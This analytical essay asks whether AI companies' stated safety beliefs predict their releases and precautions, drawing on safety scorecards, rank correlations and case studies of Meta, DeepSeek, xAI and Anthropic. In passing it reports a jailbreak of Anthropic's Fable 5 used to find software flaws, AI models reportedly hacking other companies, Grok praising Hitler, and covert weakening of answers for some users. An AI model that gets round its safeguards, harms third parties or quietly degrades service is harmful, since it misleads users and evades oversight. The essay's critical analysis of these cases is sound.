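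The passage became famous because one of the researchers, Helen Toner, sat on OpenAI's board. Futurism, drawing on reporting by the *New York Times*, described an email in which Altman reprimanded Toner and said the paper put OpenAI at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation. In Toner's account, reported by Fortune (2024), the paper brought the board's conflict with Altman to a crisis. She said that after years of innocuous-sounding explanations, the four directors who dismissed Altman could no longer believe what he told them. According to The Decoder, Altman saw it as a "very normal and healthy boardroom debate" and reportedly admitted to being ham-fisted but not to being manipulative. The episode suggests that Altman thought an unfavourable comparison of the two companies' signals could do real harm, but it is not evidence about Anthropic's motives.

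Anthropic's delay supports a narrower conclusion than the one CSET drew. A signal's cost depends on what the company expected to lose when it sent the signal, not on losses that look enormous in hindsight. ChatGPT's success surprised almost everyone, and Anthropic could not have known in 2022 how much a chatbot would be worth.

The delay also ended once a rival had released a similar product. Later versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contain much the same condition, which the competition view would predict. Critics say Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only models slightly behind the best. They say it abandoned this policy in 2024 with Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as a frontier model.

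Still, Anthropic was a young company that needed money and customers, and it held back a product that most startups would have launched. That is fairly good evidence that its leaders took the risk of a race seriously in 2022, but weak evidence about what they would do four years later, with shareholders and far more at stake.

### How far a signal should move an observer

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Here, an observer starts with some probability that a company is sincere. When the company acts, the observer estimates how likely a sincere company would have been to act that way, and how likely an insincere one would have been. The numbers in the following example are invented.

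Suppose 100 of 200 companies are sincere. Suppose also that 90% of the sincere companies would publish a manifesto about AI's dangers, and that 80% of the insincere ones would too, because manifestos help with recruiting. Then 90 sincere and 80 insincere companies would publish one, so the probability that a company with a manifesto is sincere is 90 / (90 + 80), or 53%. That is three percentage points higher than the 50% an observer would estimate without seeing the manifesto.

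Now suppose that 40% of sincere companies would accept a long and expensive delay, but only 5% of insincere ones would. A company that accepts the delay then has a 40 / (40 + 5), or 89%, probability of being sincere.

The difference comes from the ratio of the two percentages. A manifesto multiplies the odds of sincerity by 90/80, or 1.125, and a delay by 40/5, or 8. Ten manifestos would raise the probability to 76% if each were independent evidence. Ten manifestos by the same chief executive are far from independent, so the probability would stay much closer to 53%.

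If a company does not delay, the probability that it is sincere falls to 39%, since on the same numbers 60 sincere and 95 insincere companies do not delay. This is a smaller change than a delay produces, because most sincere companies wouldn't delay either.

People who hold different views can put different numbers into the same formula. Someone who thinks competition overrides sincere beliefs might say that only 8% of sincere companies would be able to delay. A delay then raises the probability of sincerity to just 62%, and carrying on lowers it only to 49%, so a company's failure to stop is almost no evidence of what its leaders believe. A sceptic about motives would instead raise the share of insincere companies that would delay. If investors reward announcements of delays, as they may have done in November, more insincere companies will make them. If that share is 20% instead of 5%, a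 delay raises the probability of sincerity to 67%.

Nobody has measured these percentages for real AI companies. The closest available evidence is research comparing what several companies promised with what the researchers could document.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, such as testing models before release and reporting their limitations. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the wording of the commitments to break them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each one.

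The scores were based only on what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights.

All 16 companies had accepted much the same commitments, so signing evidently predicted little about how much a company would later document. But Wang and colleagues cannot say whether signing changed anything because, unlike King and Lenox in their study of the chemical industry, they had no comparison group of companies that didn't sign.

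The scores also need careful reading. The two researchers initially agreed on 75.6% of the combinations, and OpenAI leads Anthropic by a single indicator. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Many companies got full marks for watermarking because they make no audio or image models to watermark. Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps to market them.

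Companies never promised to publish evidence for most of the commitments, so a score of zero may mean that a company did the work without disclosing it. The study also mostly covers cheap, visible precautions, for which all three views make the same prediction.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safe development (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon), averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Companies that care about safety may be more likely to join such bodies, but these six also have large policy and research departments, and the commitments suit companies that build frontier models better than companies that mainly use them. Money alone doesn't explain the gap, since Nvidia scored 50% and Apple far less, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

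### What safety frameworks commit companies to

A company may accept somebody else's list of commitments without thinking hard about it. Companies write their own safety frameworks, so these should be more revealing. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, graded 12 of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible.

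SaferAI scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and gave firm commitments higher scores than phrases such as "may consider". Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI deliberately set a standard that no AI company could be expected to meet yet. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could promise much more than they do without devising new provisions.

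Stelling and colleagues found that many commitments are so vague that it is hard to predict what companies will decide, or to determine afterwards whether they kept their word. Most frameworks give the company discretion over the central question of pausing development and don't make clear who has the final say. SB 53, the California law, tries to make commitments more binding with fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. The fines are small for the biggest developers. In August, Anthropic was taking in $1 million about every eight minutes. The fines may also encourage companies to promise less.

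The companies' ranking only partly matches their leaders' stated views. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, although Hassabis has expressed more worry in public than Zuckerberg. Meta had described its threat scenarios in more detail, while Google DeepMind had used wording that left it more discretion. Other assessors, who also consider research and testing, rate Google DeepMind well above Meta.

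SaferAI graded companies' documents, which can differ from what the companies do. xAI's framework promised to share test results, but the company released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a document much like a system card. A draft of the framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the final version left them out. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability. The grades are also dated. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still had the pause commitment, so Anthropic's first place doesn't reflect the changes in version 3.0. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

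### The AI Safety Index

The broadest of the three scorecards is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. It used public documents, press reports and benchmark results, and sent each company a questionnaire.

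Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then gave each company letter grades in the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F, and averaged them. Anthropic came first with 2.66, about a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33.

The institute concluded that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do less on safety than their rhetoric suggests, which makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It based this partly on how the companies deal with legislators. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own.

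The index has weaknesses that its publisher mostly acknowledges. The institute cannot verify what companies report, and it keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much they disagreed. The institute also campaigns on the subject. It organised an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is wide scientific agreement that it is safe, and one of the index's indicators records whether a company endorsed that statement. Another indicator gives credit for answering the institute's questionnaire, and the five companies that answered it hold the top five places. They may have answered because they take safety seriously, but their answers also gave the reviewers favourable evidence that the other four companies did not provide.

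### Comparing professed concern with the index

A company can fall short of its own words and still do more than a company that expresses less concern. The institute's finding is about the gap between a company's words and its actions, but a forecaster choosing which company to trust cares more about whether the companies that express the most concern also do the most.

Spearman's rank correlation can test this. It compares two orderings of the same companies and gives 1 if they match exactly, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. With n companies, the coefficient is 1 − 6S / (n × (n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each company's two ranks.

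One ranking comes from the index. The other ranks companies by how much concern their leaders have expressed, which readers have to judge for themselves, so the table's version is only an illustration. It puts xAI fourth because Musk has warned about AI for years, and Mistral last because the index's reviewers found that its leaders consistently play down the danger. The leaders of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, both Chinese developers, have published little on the subject.

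| Company | Professed concern (illustrative rank) | Index rank | Index score | Squared difference in ranks | Risk-assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 2.66 | 0 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2.28 | 0 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 2.01 | 0 | C+ |
| xAI | 4 | 7 | 0.65 | 9 | D- |
| Z.ai | 5 | 5 | 0.88 | 0 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6 | 6 | 0.87 | 0 | F |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 8 | 0.47 | 1 | F |
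| Meta | 8 | 4 | 1.32 | 16 | D+ |
| Mistral | 9 | 9 | 0.33 | 0 | F |

The squares add up to 26, so the coefficient is 1 − (6 × 26) / (9 × 80), or 0.78, which is a strong correlation. A random ordering of the nine companies would match the index this well only about once in a hundred tries.

Most of the agreement comes from the three companies at the top. Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six companies remain and the squared rank differences still add up to 26. The coefficient is then 1 − (6 × 26) / (6 × 35), or 0.26, and about a third of random orders would give one at least that high. Professed concern seems to separate the three leaders from everyone else, but it does little to predict the order of the rest.

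The result also depends on where the reader ranks two companies that are hard to place. One is xAI. Musk has expressed far more concern than the company has, and the reviewers found no evidence that it engages with existential safety. A reader who went by the company's communications instead of Musk's might move xAI down to eighth place, which would raise the coefficient to 0.87 for all nine companies and 0.54 for the six. Another reader might give Musk more credit for signing the 2023 letter that called for a pause and put xAI second, which would lower the coefficient for all nine to 0.63.

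Changing Meta's rank makes a bigger difference. The reviewers noticed that Meta had begun to take the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership, and Zuckerberg's July 2025 letter was cautious about releasing everything. Moving Meta from eighth to fourth on those grounds is debatable, but it turns a weak correlation into a strong one, at 0.95 for all nine companies and 0.83 for the six.

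The result also depends on when the companies were scored. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December, covered the same companies except Mistral. For those eight, the original order of professed concern gives a coefficient of 0.90 with the December scores and 0.69 with the summer ones. Among the five below the leaders, it falls from 0.60 to −0.30. Those five had scored between 0.98 and 1.17 in December, so small changes in a few grades were enough to reorder them.

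### Other explanations for the correlation

Even a stable correlation would not show that beliefs guide conduct, because the three leading companies have much in common besides their executives' essays. All of them have the money to hire large safety teams, pay outside testers and write long system cards, and all build models capable enough to need such work. They also attract more attention from journalists and officials than Z.ai does. A company with those resources and that much scrutiny might produce both the essays and the precautions, whatever its founders thought.

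Wealth does not fully explain the scores. Alibaba is much richer than Z.ai but scored almost the same, and xAI scored below both even though SpaceX owns it. Nine companies are too few to separate the effects of wealth, nationality, technical position and belief. Nationality matters because Chinese companies often follow official standards where American ones publish voluntary commitments, so an index that relies on company documents may undervalue what Chinese companies do. The institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation to reduce this problem.

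Hindsight is harder to remove, because anyone who ranks the manifestos today already knows roughly how the companies behaved and will be tempted to read Musk's warnings as empty and Amodei's as sincere. Moving xAI down or Meta up would be reasonable, but either change would strengthen the correlation, so an analyst who has seen the scores should hesitate to make it. The index's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so it would also be wrong to rank Google DeepMind by Hassabis's July essay or Meta by Zuckerberg's August essay. A better study would ask several readers to rank statements published before a fixed date, and would record their rankings before any scores came out.

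The index also grades some statements directly. One indicator covers whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. Others cover whether the company has signed various codes and commitments, or published a strategy for existential safety. Leaders who write essays worrying about AI raise their company's score on these indicators, so part of the correlation between a company's stated views and its score exists because the score counts those statements.

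Scorecards can also change what they measure. Rosenstock warns that once people know how a signal affects rewards, it may stop meaning what it did. A company can read the 37 indicators and publish the documents it needs to score well. The public gains something if the documents are true, but the next edition will then be a poorer guide to which companies were careful without being asked.

### What the companies test

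Using only the index's risk-assessment grades removes some of this circularity. These grades cover six indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and lets outside experts examine them before release. The institute told its reviewers to consider the assessments companies had carried out rather than ones they had promised.

Companies with the same grade each get the average of the places they occupy together. The three leaders all have a C+, so each ranks 2, the average of first, second and third. Meta ranks 4 and xAI ranks 5. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed, so each ranks 7.5, the average of sixth to ninth. The short formula is not exact when there are ties, so the coefficient has to be calculated as the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks.

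The coefficient is 0.74 for all nine companies, nearly the same as before, but 0.07 without the three leaders, which is almost no relation. For the remaining six, moving Meta up to fourth place in professed concern raises it to 0.85, while moving xAI down to eighth instead lowers it to −0.37. The same xAI change had raised the coefficient for the overall index. It lowers this one because xAI did badly overall but tested its models slightly more than the four companies that failed.

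The gap between the leaders and the rest therefore remains when the comparison focuses on testing, which is some evidence that the leaders' professed concern is more than talk. The evidence is not strong, because reviewers can only grade tests that companies disclose, and testing costs much less than holding a model back. The grades are also low. Reviewers found that none of the nine companies had run controlled trials on its flagship model to measure how much it helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work. A concerned company could correct that last fault at fairly little expense and without much publicity, so this sort of conduct could help distinguish the positioning view from the competition view.

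Testing the models is another way around the problem of documents. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. The tracker comes from Gray Swan, a security startup co-founded by Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee.

The result is consistent with the index, where DeepSeek and Mistral, which both publish open weights, rank at the bottom. But it does not show that beliefs caused the difference, because a developer with less money and fewer safety staff would probably produce worse-behaved models whatever its leaders said they believed.

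## Whether release decisions match what companies say about openness and caution

A release is a single decision with a date, whereas scorecards average many kinds of conduct over months or years. Outsiders can therefore compare a release with what the company's leader was saying at the time. In 2026, Meta had to decide whether to publish the weights of its best models, and Anthropic had to decide whether to hold back a model it considered dangerous.

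### What Meta opened and what it kept closed

In July 2024 Zuckerberg published a letter called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" along with the weights of Llama 3.1, Meta's most capable model at the time. He argued that open models free developers from dependence on one supplier, and that a model is likely to be safer when many people can inspect it. He added that Meta, unlike companies with closed models, didn't make its money by selling access to them, so it could give Llama away without losing revenue. The release was as consistent with Meta's commercial interests as with his stated beliefs.

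A year later, Zuckerberg still wanted to share the benefits of AI as broadly as possible, but he wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its expensively rebuilt research group, and kept the weights private. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy and reported that its shares jumped 6%. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg promised new open models in the Muse family in future.

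Someone relying on the 2024 letter would have wrongly expected Meta to release Muse Spark openly, though the 2025 letter gave some warning. The usual commercial explanation, that companies release open models when they are behind, would have led to the same mistake, because Meta closed its best model while it was still trying to catch up. Meta may have wanted a return on the billions it had spent on the model, but if commercial motives can explain both opening and closing a model, they don't help predict which will happen.

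When Zuckerberg's op-ed appeared in late July, Meta had not yet published the weights of any Muse model. It first did so on 10 August, the day of his long essay, when it released Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters, or individual weights. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta distilled it from a larger Muse model and chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial.

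Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Fortune (2026) described as Meta's most advanced model on the market. Patience (2026) pointed out in *Meta Reopens Its Models* that Meta had launched the model with closed weights five days earlier. He thinks Meta's openness is best understood as a way to get its AI onto hardware it does not control.

Meta kept the promise on 15 October. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta gave the open version additional safety training because outsiders would be able to modify it. The licence is more restrictive than Glimmer's, with "limited commercial terms" under which many developers, though not all, can use the model for free.

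But three days earlier, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) had introduced the company's most capable models. Meta offered them through an API, which lets developers use a model running on the company's servers, but did not publish their weights at the time. If it had, it could not have called the weaker Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model.

Meta said Muse Wonder could compete at the technological frontier (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). Meta gave away its previous model rather than its best one. Giving away its best model at that point would have counted against the positioning view.

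Zuckerberg can reasonably defend a few months of closed use as a trial, because Meta can't recall weights once it has published them. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 ten weeks after launching the model. It says the model met the thresholds in its safety framework, but it promised the full evaluation report for later. For an open model, the report should come before the weights, because by the time outsiders find a fault in the report, anyone may have a copy of the weights.

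So far, Zuckerberg's specific promise has predicted Meta's conduct well, but his general philosophy has been less useful. Meta's best model was always closed from April to mid-October. Future releases could show whether Meta opens models when they pass its tests or when it has a successor to sell.

Critics of the August essay disagreed about whether Meta should open its models. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute. He pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including Meta's own, had hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, supported open models but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's.

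### Openness at DeepSeek, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI

DeepSeek is the best example of a company whose stated support for openness predicts its releases. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told 36Kr in 2024 that a closed model gives only a temporary advantage when the technology is changing so fast, and that publishing research earns a company respect. DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model that December and of R1, its first widely used reasoning model, in January 2025. Each was the company's best model when it came out.

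A commercial motive could explain those two releases, since DeepSeek was a little-known company looking for attention. Once R1 made it famous, DeepSeek had much more to gain from charging for exclusive access, but it kept publishing the weights of its main models through 2025. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it a failing grade for safety frameworks because it had not published one. Liang's statements about openness were a good guide to how DeepSeek released its models, but not to how it handled safety.

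Mistral began in September 2023 with a small model that anyone could use freely. Five months later it kept the weights of its new flagship, Mistral Large, private and announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day. In May 2025 it also kept the weights of Medium 3, another commercial model, private, but that December it released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0. Mistral never promised to open every model, so these decisions did not break a promise. Still, whether Mistral planned to sell a model was a better guide to whether it would publish it than the company's statements about openness.

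OpenAI sells access to closed models and publishes smaller ones. In August 2025 it released the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Altman had postponed the release that July for more safety tests. OpenAI's researchers trained a version to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, to find out what a malicious user could do with the weights. They concluded that even this version fell short of the "High" threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework.

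This precaution was specific to open weights, and it fits what OpenAI says about danger. The choice of models fits its business, because gpt-oss was good enough to attract developers but not good enough to replace OpenAI's best paid models. Altman's wish to put general AI in as many hands as possible does not by itself explain that choice, since a cheap subscription would also serve it.

Musk has followed a similar pattern at xAI. He sued OpenAI in February 2024, complaining in part that it had abandoned openness, and xAI published the weights of its Grok-1 model the next month. In August 2025 xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, when it was already selling Grok 4.

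### How the open-weights letter gained its signatures

The largest sellers of closed models did not initially sign the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The State of AI listed 25 early signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral, and noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had "sat this one out". Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft then posted the letter with a longer list that included OpenAI. Google and xAI's owner, SpaceX, also signed. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic had still not signed.

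All the letter's requests were to policymakers, so a company could sign it without promising to publish anything. Nvidia and the other signatories described businesses "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using smaller, specialised models for everything else. That division suits OpenAI and Google, which both offer smaller open models and charge for their best ones, so neither had to change its business to sign.

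Even if every word of the letter is true, signing it did not commit OpenAI or Google to openness. A forecaster who took their signatures in July as a sign that either company would openly release a flagship model would have read too much into them.

Anthropic's absence from the letter is a little more informative. The company has never published the weights of a Claude model. The signatories also defended distillation as a widely used technique, although they accepted that companies may have legitimate complaints about unlawful copying. If Amodei had signed, he would have endorsed arguments he had just disputed in public, so his refusal shows at least some consistency. It also protects Anthropic's revenue, which depends on other developers being unable to copy its models.

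### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to sell it to the general public. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. The Future of Life Institute reported that some of these searches cost less than $50 each. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, on the condition that they use the model only for cybersecurity.

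Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that its decision to restrict the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, including from misuse in biology. Someone who had read only the policy would not have predicted the restriction, and Amodei's broader warnings about misuse for destruction were a better guide.

Anthropic had also reviewed an early version for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. This was its first such review, held to gain assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. Staff began using that version on 24 February, the day Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. The system card does not connect the two events.

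A day's review inside the company is evidence against the positioning view because outsiders can't see it, but only modest evidence because such a precaution takes little effort. The evidence would be stronger if someone other than Anthropic had disclosed the review.

Some security experts thought the wider restriction was justified. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a senior executive at the security company Corridor, called Glasswing "a big deal, and really necessary." He thought defenders had only about six months before open-weight models became a problem. The article discloses that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic.

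### Fable 5 two months later

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer such abilities to all its users once it had strong enough safeguards. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards.

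When classifiers detect a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A paid search for jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards, found no universal one in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

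Anthropic said openly that it had accepted overly broad safeguards so that it could release the model quickly. For the time being, it sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. In the same announcement, it advertised the new model's help with drug design, so it was blocking work that some customers would have paid for. A company interested only in appearances could have set much narrower limits and still claimed to be careful.

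The two-month restriction is consistent with all three views. If Amodei's beliefs guided the company, it should have waited for safeguards and then released the model, which it did. If Anthropic was positioning itself, a dramatic warning followed by a launch would have been good publicity. If competition drove the decision, the wait should have been brief, and it was, although no rival's release is known to have forced Anthropic to end it. The breadth of the blocking is more useful evidence than the length of the wait, because the blocking remained a disadvantage for Anthropic after Fable 5 was on sale.

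### What caution was worth to Anthropic

The restriction probably cost Anthropic less than it appears to have. Mythos Preview was more than twice the price of Fable 5, so during the restriction Anthropic was supplying a small number of important organisations at a much higher price. It also seems to have been short of computing power. Even in June, it planned to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks and to restore it when capacity allowed. If so, Anthropic could not have served everyone in April anyway, and it lost fewer sales by restricting access.

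In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson adds other benefits. Anthropic began keeping all business customers' Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, even where it had previously promised a customer not to keep any. It says it needs the data to detect attacks and will not train models on it. Thompson thinks the data is so valuable that Anthropic will eventually train on it if customers don't leave. Anthropic describes the policy as a real disadvantage with customers. They could both be right about the present, and later events can test his prediction.

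In Thompson's more troubling example, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with weakened answers for users who seemed to be building their own frontier language models. It disclosed the practice in the system card but did not tell affected users when it happened. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and said it was worried about speeding up developers who might lack adequate safeguards. After criticism, it began passing such requests to Opus 4.8 and telling the user.

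The rule followed from Amodei's professed fear of a race, but it also hampered competitors, and Anthropic did not apply it to its own researchers, who used Claude to build the next Claude. That is a good reason to give the safety explanation less weight here than for biology, where blocking hurt Anthropic's standing with customers.

Thompson thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe that they alone take the danger seriously enough, and that this belief makes decisions that help the business feel like duties. If he is right, knowing that they are sincere would not help a forecaster much in predicting what Anthropic will give up.

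### The Commerce Department's order

Three days after the launch, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted for selected users. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

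The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic objected that this was a narrow jailbreak. It later reported that several weaker models had found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Outsiders could not fully judge the dispute because the government had not published its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it.

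The order was an awkward test of Amodei's beliefs because he had asked for a regulator that could block unsafe models. Thompson wondered why Anthropic would fight a government that was doing what the company claimed to want. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it supports such a power under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop almost all new releases across the industry.

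That position is coherent, since aviation regulators don't ground an aircraft without explaining why. But a company that only wanted to keep selling its product would have made much the same objection.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, technical staff to help test them, and computing power for government research. These promises are specific enough for officials to check. They also reduce the chance that Anthropic will again lose its best product for nearly three weeks, so the company has a strong commercial reason to keep them.

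### Safety documents that came late in 2025

The restrictions on Mythos were unusual and expensive, but in 2025 three developers whose leaders had warned publicly about AI failed to take the common and inexpensive step of publishing a system card on time.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 without a model card. The company called the release experimental and said it would publish a card when the model was generally available. It published a short card about three weeks later, then a fuller report. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the transparency promises it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that the model had undergone rigorous checks, including by outside testers.

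OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That distinction is reasonable if the company defines it beforehand, but OpenAI decides for itself which of its models count as frontier models. A month later, it launched a web page of safety results that included GPT-4.1.

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July and published its model card on 20 August, six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, an outside safety adviser to the company, said in the meantime that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI had not published the results, so nobody outside could assess them.

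When a card came out late, customers used the model for weeks without knowing the test results, and critics could not object in time to affect the release, even if the company had run the tests. Anthropic, whose leader professed the most concern, did best. It published its cards for Claude Opus 4 and its other major 2025 models on the day of release. Publishing on time was a small burden for all four companies, so competition is a poor excuse for publishing late.

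SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety report when they release a new frontier model in California, so publishing one on time now shows mainly that a company obeys the law. What companies choose to include in the report is more informative, and it still varies widely. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and xAI a D.

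### Musk's warnings and xAI's releases

Musk is the hardest case for predicting conduct from beliefs. In 2014 he called AI probably the biggest threat to humanity's existence and compared building it to summoning a demon. He had no AI company then, and he repeated the warning for years. His fear is very likely sincere by the same test that favours Amodei, whose concern about AI also came before his company.

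xAI's conduct is nevertheless among the worst on record. The institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They found that xAI had published no data on how well its models can do AI research, and that no procedure connected a breach of its danger thresholds to the decision to release a model. In six months the company fell from fourth place to seventh.

Competition explains part of this, since xAI started years after OpenAI and Google DeepMind and had to move fast to catch up. But a model card is a visible precaution that costs almost nothing compared with training Grok 4, so even a purely cynical developer had reason to do more than xAI did. None of the three views predicts that a company would neglect such a precaution.

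Musk's fear of AI was a poor guide to xAI's precautions, perhaps partly because he had his own idea of what would reduce the danger. When he announced xAI in 2023, he argued that a system devoted to understanding the universe would find humanity too interesting to destroy. Someone who believes that will care more about an AI's curiosity and honesty than about tests for help with biological weapons. This belief helps explain Musk's conduct, but it doesn't show that xAI was careful. On 8 July 2025, the day before Grok 4's launch, the existing Grok chatbot praised Hitler on X. xAI did not postpone the launch, though it apologised and blamed a change to the code around the model.

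Another explanation is that xAI had nothing in place to make its daily decisions reflect Musk's fears. Anthropic has a trust and OpenAI has a safety committee, but xAI, which began as a Nevada benefit corporation, had given up even that status by May 2024. Without a strong safety team or an independent body with power over releases, a founder's warnings have little influence when he is busy or in a hurry.

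Musk is only one case, and his companies may depend unusually heavily on his attention. Still, his case suggests that forecasters should give little weight to a founder's fears, even sincere ones, until the company has staff whose job is to act on them.

### Where belief predicts more than business does

The table pairs each stated belief with the release decision it would have predicted. The last column marks whether someone who knew only the company's commercial position could have predicted the outcome equally well. These judgements were made with hindsight, and some are close. DeepSeek's openness and Anthropic's broad blocking of biology questions are the best evidence that stated beliefs predict decisions.

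| Company | Professed belief | Prediction | Outcome | Does commercial position predict it equally well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | Open models are safer and benefit everyone | Publishes its best weights | Published Llama 3.1 | Yes |
| Meta, 2026 | Everyone should have superintelligence | Publishes its best weights | Opened Muse Spark 1.2 after launching a better closed model | Yes |
| DeepSeek | It will not close its models | Publishes its best weights | Did so through 2025, even after R1 made it famous | Only at first |
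| Mistral | Open models, with some commercial exceptions | Publishes most weights | Opened some flagships and closed others | Yes |
| OpenAI | AI should be in as many hands as possible | Offers wide access, perhaps with open weights | Published smaller models and sold the best | Yes |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Powerful models can help people cause great destruction | Holds back a dangerous model | Restricted it for two months | Partly, given high prices and scarce computing power |
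| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Misuse in biology is a grave danger | Accepts expensive safeguards | Sent most biology questions to a weaker model | No |
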